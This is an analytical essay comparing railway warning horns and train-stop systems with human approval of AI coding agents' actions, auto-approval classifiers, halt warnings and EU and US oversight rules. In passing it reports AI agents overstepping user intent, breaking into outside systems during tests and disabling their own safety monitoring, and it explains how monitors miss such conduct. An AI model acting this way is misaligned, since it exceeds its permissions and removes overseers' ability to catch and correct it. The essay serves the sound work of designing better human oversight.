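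Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. A plausible explanation is that people who give agents more freedom both hear of more trouble and approve more, in ways that the adjustment did not capture. Hearing about accidents is unlikely to make people careless.

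The survey probably makes developers look more careful with permission prompts than they are. Wu and colleagues discarded 251 submissions because respondents had finished suspiciously quickly. Some of these respondents were probably after the $6 payment, but any real developers among them might also rush through permission prompts.

### Prompts that nobody could judge

People can also read a prompt without knowing what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of the reports, the prompt showed a command without its effects. For instance, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. Even a careful reader would approve it unless they opened the file.

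In 80 reports the user had turned prompts off, so nobody was judging the AI's actions before they ran. These counts are weak evidence of how risky either practice is, because people report failures and not the far larger number of prompts, or sessions without prompts, where nothing went wrong. The SPAD statistics for trains with AWS isolated had the same problem.

### Moving to automatic approval

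A user who tires of approval prompts can tell the agent to proceed without them. This is closer to isolating AWS than to cancelling a horn.

Anthropic's study of Claude Code users in early 2026 found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reported. The share rose to more than 40% among users with 750 or more sessions, according to a summary by the website jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

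The combination suggests that many people stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when it goes wrong. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers described working this way. Watching can be a reasonable substitute for approval when a mistake is easy to undo, but it is a poor one for a command that deletes a database in a second. More developers intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%).

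More automatic approval does not necessarily mean less care. Claude Code required manual approval of each action by default at the time, and Anthropic noted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026) that some of the change may come from users configuring the product to their preferences. People who have completed 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to stay, and some may have wanted fewer prompts from the beginning.

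Anthropic found that by June 2026, 62% of users had either bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command that began with "python".

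These figures also make the 97% approval rate harder to interpret. Users with broad rules never see prompts for the commands those rules cover, so the rate describes only the prompts that remain.

### Approving agents' code over time

Besides answering permission prompts, people review finished changes that agents submit to shared software projects and decide whether to accept them. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such submissions, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. This is one of the few datasets that follow the same people as they gain experience.

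The reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. They also commented less on particular lines of code, averaging 1.01 comments per review in the earliest tenth of reviews and 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient.

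Yu and colleagues think habituation fits best, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. But better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments, since reviewers comment mainly when they find something wrong, and all four of the main agents received updates that year. Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of time, and found that experience mattered more. The two effects are hard to separate, though, because experience and time increase together for any one reviewer. They acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality, so they could not tell whether the rise in approvals was justified.

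### Older evidence from security warnings

Web browsers and phones raised the same problem years before coding agents did, so researchers have had longer to study it. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings about a website's encryption, but past no more than about a quarter of either browser's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, so they were not ignoring warnings in general. Many encryption warnings came from harmless sites with badly configured certificates, and many users were right to continue. The 70% is therefore ambiguous in the same way as Anthropic's 97%.

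Vance and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, used brain imaging and eye tracking to measure habituation more directly in people who saw security warnings repeatedly over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly between days. It fell much less when the warnings kept changing in appearance.

Because brain scans measure attention rather than decisions, the researchers also ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw permission warnings while installing apps on their own phones. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller for those whose warnings varied in appearance. Since the two groups' warnings differed only in appearance, safer apps cannot explain why one group's decline was smaller. This is better evidence of habituation than any of the AI datasets provides.

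It is unclear how well the remedy would work for AI approval prompts. A coding agent's prompts already differ, because each contains a new command, but they appear in the same place and the user answers them with the same key.

### What developers changed

Developers could have tried to make people read prompts more carefully. Mostly they have asked fewer questions instead.

One method is to let an agent act freely inside a sandbox and require approval only for actions outside it. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, found that its users' lists of permitted commands were too broad. According to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, the company began running commands automatically inside a sandbox without network access and kept an "Ask Every Time" option.

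Another approach is to have software answer the prompt. According to OpenAI's documentation, its automatic reviewer decides in the person's place whether an action may leave the sandbox, but does not widen what the agent may do. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would each have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

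Anthropic's version, called auto mode, uses a classifier that sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot sway its decisions. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the work stops and a person has to decide. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

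The main evidence for this is the planted command, which auto mode would have blocked in 937 of the 1,053 sessions (89%), while the testers blocked it in 143. Anthropic also re-examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those using manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Some of the harmful actions in the manual sessions may also have run under a broad rule, without a prompt.

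Automatic reviewers also make mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic advised that switching to automatic review could be a step backwards for people who already reviewed every action carefully, and it still recommends that a person check important changes to live systems. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer would not reliably catch a model that deliberately hid its intentions.

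The companies have done less about the wording of the prompts that remain. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts make clear what an action would do and whether the user could undo it, and that users be able to reject a whole approach instead of one command at a time. This would help with opaque requests such as setup.py, but it may do little about overreach that sounds useful. Yan's prompts already described every action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, and people still approved 40% of the overreach.

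## Whether AI halt warnings would be acknowledged without thought

Software that pauses an AI agent's whole session, or suspends a training run until somebody restarts it, would interrupt people less often than permission prompts do, and for more serious reasons. Without figures on how people respond to these halts, predictions depend partly on analogy with the warning horn in train drivers' cabs.

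The argument from the railway has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Halts will be frequent.
2. Most of them will need no action except letting the work go on.
3. Answering will be easy, and leaving the work stopped will be costly.
4. People who answer many such warnings in those conditions come to answer by habit.
5. So they will answer the halt that matters by habit too.

Developers can design a system so that some of the premises are false. The premises also don't fully support the conclusion, since a person who acknowledges most halt warnings by habit may still notice an unusual one.

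### How often one person will meet a halt

Serious halts may be rare. OpenAI's after-the-fact monitor sent human reviewers about 1,000 conversations in five months, or roughly seven a day across the whole company. If halts were that rare, each person would have little chance to form a habit of acknowledging them without thought.

But the number of pauses each person sees depends on how many agents they supervise. If a monitor paused one session in 500, a programmer running five sessions a day would see about one pause every 100 working days, while someone overseeing 5,000 sessions a day would see ten a day. Companies also add monitors after things go wrong. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic paused some training partly to gain time to install real-time monitoring. Extended AWS grew in the same way: there was a good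 reason for each new magnet, but the additions meant that every driver heard more horns.

Making halts rare can also leave people unsure how to respond to them. Most British drivers go years without a TPWS stop, and some who had one misunderstood it and drove on. A person who sees one halt a year is unlikely to acknowledge it by reflex, but may not know what the notice means or whom to call.

### How many halts will be false alarms

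As with the chemical-plant alarm, even an accurate monitor will mostly stop harmless work if dangerous work is rare. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong in one session in 10,000, and a monitor catches 90% of those sessions and wrongly pauses 0.1% of the others. In a million sessions it pauses 90 dangerous ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about one pause in 12 is justified. For half the pauses to be justified, the monitor could wrongly pause only about one harmless session in 11,000.

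Developers can reduce false alarms by having other software check each alarm before it reaches a person. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustration, OpenAI's automatic reviewer left users with three interruptions out of 720. This is a good answer to the problem of too many alarms, but it is less clear that people judge the remaining halts better, because Yan's participants approved about as much overreach when they saw only the flagged actions.

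People may also relax if they know that a good system has already checked the work. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an "accuracy-trust paradox" in which more capable AI systems are harder to supervise, because people trust accurate systems more and are less likely to detect failures in automation they trust.

A false halt also takes more effort to answer properly than an unnecessary horn. A driver already below the speed limit knows at once that no braking is needed, but a person whose agent has stopped has to read what it was doing to find out that nothing is wrong, and so is more tempted to skip the reading.

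### What it costs to leave the work stopped

The developer decides how easy it is to restart the work, and can allow an instant answer, as AWS does, or impose a delay, as TPWS does.

The pressure to restart also varies more with AI agents than on the railway. A stationary train blocks the line and strands its passengers, while a paused coding agent usually delays only its own task, and a programmer running five agents can turn to the other four. The delay from halting a single session therefore often matters little.

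The pressure to keep going is much stronger for a training run. If a run uses 10,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each (both figures are invented), every idle hour costs $30,000, and pausing for ten hours until someone comes in the next morning costs $300,000. The engineer on duty will know this, and may also have a manager asking when the run will restart, as the Southall controllers had trains to keep to time.

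### Seconds and hours

Drivers learn to cancel AWS warnings quickly because they have less than three seconds to do so. An AI operator has no such deadline and can read for an hour, run the command on a copy of the files or ask a colleague. This is the most obvious reason to doubt that the railway habit will carry over.

But people may not use the extra time. The phone users in Vance and colleagues' field experiment could take as long as they liked, yet they heeded the warnings less as the weeks went by.

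Manzey and colleagues' experiments are better evidence against the premise, because people in them seldom ignored alarms they could check unless they had more to do at the same time. An operator with one halted agent and good records of its work may therefore read carefully for years, but one with 40 agents and nominally the same hours probably won't.

### What the person can see for themselves

Drivers who cancelled warnings by habit usually came to no harm, because they could still see the signal. At the 4,000 presses a year assumed earlier for each driver, 10,000 drivers would press the button 40 million times a year, while Britain had about 600 signals passed at danger (SPADs) a year in the later 1990s. Many of those presses must have been automatic, but in nearly every case the driver looked at the signal anyway or had no need to.

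An AI operator may have only the halt notice to look at. If the notice shows a command that runs an unfamiliar file, or a summary that the agent wrote, the operator cannot judge it without finding more evidence. Clicking "continue" also restarts the work, whereas pressing the AWS button only silences the horn and leaves the driver in charge of a moving train with a signal still to come. A driver who presses the button without thinking therefore has a second chance to notice the danger, which an operator has only if they keep watching the agent or it stops again.

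The analogy probably understates the risk. Developers can reduce that risk by showing evidence that does not come from the agent, such as the sandbox's own list of changed files, and by making more of the work reversible. Restoring a wrongly deleted folder from a backup may take ten minutes, whereas a train collision cannot be undone. But the halts that matter most will tend to concern actions outside the sandbox, such as sending a message or changing a live system, which are the hardest to reverse.

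### Who bears the danger

A train driver sits at the front of the train and can die in a crash, as the driver who passed the red signal at Ladbroke Grove did. An AI operator usually loses little personally when an agent damages someone else's systems, which suggests that operators will take less care than drivers.

The difference in personal danger probably matters less for habit than it first appears. Drivers who cancelled horns automatically had their own lives at stake, but they were inattentive rather than choosing to take a risk. Personal danger should matter more when people deliberately choose to run without protection. The Great Western controllers who left the AWS off were in an office, away from the danger, as most AI operators are. But being in danger doesn't always stop people from making that choice, since the crew at Wootton Bassett opened the isolating cock on the locomotive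 they were riding.

### What gets through when people read only some halts

Anthropic's planted command gives some direct support to the conclusion that people will answer even the halt that matters by habit, though about one tester in seven refused it. It is more useful to ask what share of real problems people will let through than whether they will answer by habit. That share depends on how much they read.

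If an operator gets 200 halts a week, reading each one carefully for five minutes would take nearly 17 hours, or about two-fifths of a 40-hour week. Clicking through them at five seconds each would take about 17 minutes. An employer who expects careful reading but allows only an hour a week for it is in effect asking the operator to click through most of the halts.

Suppose also that two of the 200 halts are real problems, that careful reading catches 90% of these, and that clicking catches none. If the operator picks at random which halts to read, the results are as follows.

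| Halts read carefully | Time per week | Real problems that get through |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 16.7 hours | 10% |
| 100 | 8.5 hours | 55% |
| 40 | 3.6 hours | 82% |
| 10 | 1.1 hours | 96% |
| None | 17 minutes | 100% |

Reading half the halts lets through more than half the problems, because even careful reading misses some.

Choosing the right halts to read helps more than reading more of them. If a quick glance, or a piece of software, could pick out 40 halts that contained 80% of the real problems, the operator would spend the same 3.6 hours and let through only 28% of those problems. An operator who read halts at random would need more than 13 hours to do as well. So an operator who approves most halts quickly may be sorting them sensibly. Sorting fails if the dangerous halts look like the others, as a request to run setup.py does.

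In the example, whether clicking without reading is reasonable depends on how serious the problems are. Reading everything takes nearly 17 hours a week and catches 1.8 problems, or a little over nine hours per problem. That is not worth it if the typical problem is a mess in a test folder that takes 20 minutes to clean up, but it is well worth it if the typical problem is a deleted customer database. Drivers never had to make this calculation, because looking at a signal takes about a second and missing a red one can kill people.

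In practice, most people will spend between five seconds and five minutes on each halt. Yan's participants who saw only flagged actions took 12 seconds on each, and at that pace 200 halts take 40 minutes. An operator reading a long technical log that quickly would probably let through even more than those participants did with short, plain prompts.

### Who can release the halt

Designers can change what it takes to restart the work. The table compares five arrangements, each with 200 halts a week. It assumes that writing a reason takes 30 seconds, a colleague takes half an hour to get to each halt and five minutes to read it, the fixed delay is ten minutes, and a condition takes two hours to clear. The figures for paused work are totals across all the agents, and other work can continue in the meantime.

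| What releases the halt | Railway counterpart | People's time per week | Paused work per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One click | The AWS button | 17 minutes | 17 minutes |
| A stated reason | The experimental AWS that required the signal's colour | 1.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| A second person | The call to the signaller after a TPWS stop | 17 hours | 117 hours |
| A fixed delay | TPWS holding the brakes on for about a minute | 17 minutes | 33 hours |
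| The condition clearing | ATP, which the driver cannot cancel while going too fast | Depends on the repair | 400 hours |

Requiring a reason is easy, but people who have to type one 200 times a week will soon paste in the same phrase. A question with a checkable answer would work better, such as which database the command will delete. Software can often check the answer and refuse a wrong one, whereas the experimental AWS could not fully check the colour a driver gave. The operator then has to take in at least one fact about the halt, though not necessarily the one that makes the command dangerous.

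Software can send a halt warning to a second person anywhere in the company, which is much easier than finding a second person to help a driver alone in a cab. How much this helps depends on whether the second person judges independently. If each person misses half of the real problems and they work separately, both will miss a quarter of them. If the second person copies the first person's judgment half the time and judges independently otherwise, both will miss about 38%. Each may also read less carefully, believing the other will catch anything serious.

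The second person also needs information that the first operator did not have. A colleague who sees only what the first operator saw, and a note that the first operator found no problem, is in much the same position as the signaller at Wootton Bassett, who had no SPAD alarm and accepted the driver's account.

A fixed delay removes the reward for clicking quickly, since the work will not restart any sooner, but it doesn't make anyone read the warning. The freight driver at Purley found a way to shorten the one-minute wait to 30 seconds, and a bored operator can leave and return when the ten minutes are up.

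Companies have begun to use much longer delays in AI development. In November 2026 Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using any model more advanced than its existing ones to help build later models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The shorter wait suggests that competition makes delay difficult even for a company whose chief executive favours it. Amodei said the wait might lengthen over time.

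People are unlikely to respond out of habit to a wait that happens a few times a year, so what they do during it matters more. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry, safety and security staff can use the new model during the 14 days, so they could gather evidence about it. If nobody has to act on that evidence, the model goes into use on the fifteenth day whatever they have found.

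OpenAI and Anthropic responded differently after their agents broke into outside systems in 2026. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings where models practise such tasks, and resumed most of them within weeks. Axios reported on 1 September that some were still paused, pending manual review or updates to the monitoring tools. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job.

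If work is held until a condition clears, no one can end the halt just by waiting or clicking. But this is the most expensive arrangement in the table, and somebody still has to decide whether the condition has cleared. If the same company sets the condition and judges it, the pressure to restart moves from the operator to the people who write the criteria.

A company can also misjudge whether it needs a halt. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its safeguards prevented misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training and testing after incidents it had announced in July. It also agreed to an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

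No arrangement suits every halt. One click to acknowledge the warning is enough where the operator can undo the action and the work is inexpensive. Waiting for a second person with separate evidence is worthwhile for actions that could damage other people's systems. Holding work until a condition clears makes sense only for the few halts a year when stopping for days would do less harm than wrongly continuing.

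### Switching the halts off

A halt that is hard to clear gives people a reason to switch off the whole system. The Southall train's AWS was switched off for this reason, and many users of coding agents have similarly turned off permission prompts.

Suppose a strict halt system stops 95% of serious problems when it is on, but people find it so tiresome that they switch it off in 30% of sessions. It then stops about 67% overall. A milder system that stops only 75%, but that people leave on in 95% of sessions, stops about 71%. The strict system stops more only if people switch it off in fewer than 25% of sessions.

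People are most likely to switch the system off where it interrupts them most, which may be where the agent is doing the riskiest things. If so, the strict system does worse than these figures suggest, since they are based on people switching it off at random. On the other hand, a company can forbid its employees to switch the halts off, though it can't forbid independent programmers working at home.

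Switching halt warnings off is also harder to notice than approving them without thought. A log of quick approvals gives reviewers a reason to investigate, but a session with the warnings off looks the same on a chart as one in which nothing went wrong. On the railway, only people could isolate the equipment, but in October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had weakened their own safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

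AI companies could easily copy the railway's remedies. The AI equivalent of the Southern Region's seals is a conspicuous record that halts are off, naming the person responsible, and an off setting that expires at the end of the session so that the next user does not inherit it. By the reasoning of Uff's recommendation on isolated trains, a company could let an agent continue without halts only if the agent could no longer do serious damage, for example because the company had removed its access to the internet and to live systems.

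There should also be an approved way to continue with reduced permissions when a halt is faulty. If people under pressure can only choose between stopping indefinitely and having no protection, they will choose no protection, as the driver did at Oxford.

### What the law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

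Article 14 is mainly about a person stopping a machine. With a halt warning, the machine has stopped or is about to stop, and a person decides whether it continues. The article does not specify who may restart a system or what they must check first, so a single "continue" button would not obviously breach it. Its general requirement for effective oversight might rule out restarts that people always approve without reading the warning, but a court or regulator would have to interpret it that way.

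Article 14 requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The forum post that described the accuracy-trust paradox was therefore wrong, at least as a description of the text, to complain that the article did not acknowledge such problems. This requirement is modest and probably ineffective, since developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew of security incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not.

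The only strict rule about a second person applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A user of such a system may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, so the second person cannot merely endorse the first one's answer. The rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

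None of these duties binds high-risk systems yet, because the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and running critical infrastructure. Annex III does not list coding agents as such, so most of the approval prompts researchers have studied would fall outside Article 14 even then.

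Checking compliance will be difficult, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses that problem. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists. To find out whether people think before they restart a system, the inspector could plant a halt for which the right response is known, as Anthropic's research vendor did, and count how many people refuse to restart.

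In the United States, the debate has been about halts that a company could not lift by itself. In June 2026 Amodei argued that the government should have legal power to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill under which the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A judge would make the decision, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

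Amodei (2026) goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. The proposal's five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a waiting period before new models help to build their successors, and limits on how fast capabilities may advance. As Parekh summarises it, the government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases. Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

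The power over training matters because a model can do damage before its release. In OpenAI's summer incident, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while undergoing tests. A power limited to releases would have come too late, much as AWS braking at a red signal comes too late for a train at 125 mph.

Officials using such a power would be unlikely to develop the drivers' habit of cancelling warnings without thought. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. If five companies each did both for four models a year, officials would see 40 assessments, fewer than one a week, and could spend days on each.

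Officials could still drift towards approving everything, as the controllers at Great Western did with trains whose AWS was isolated, because nearly every approval would end safely and every refusal would bring complaints about delay. They would also depend on the companies for evidence. The outside evaluators, who would have nearly the same access as employees, would reduce that dependence if officials could hear from them directly.
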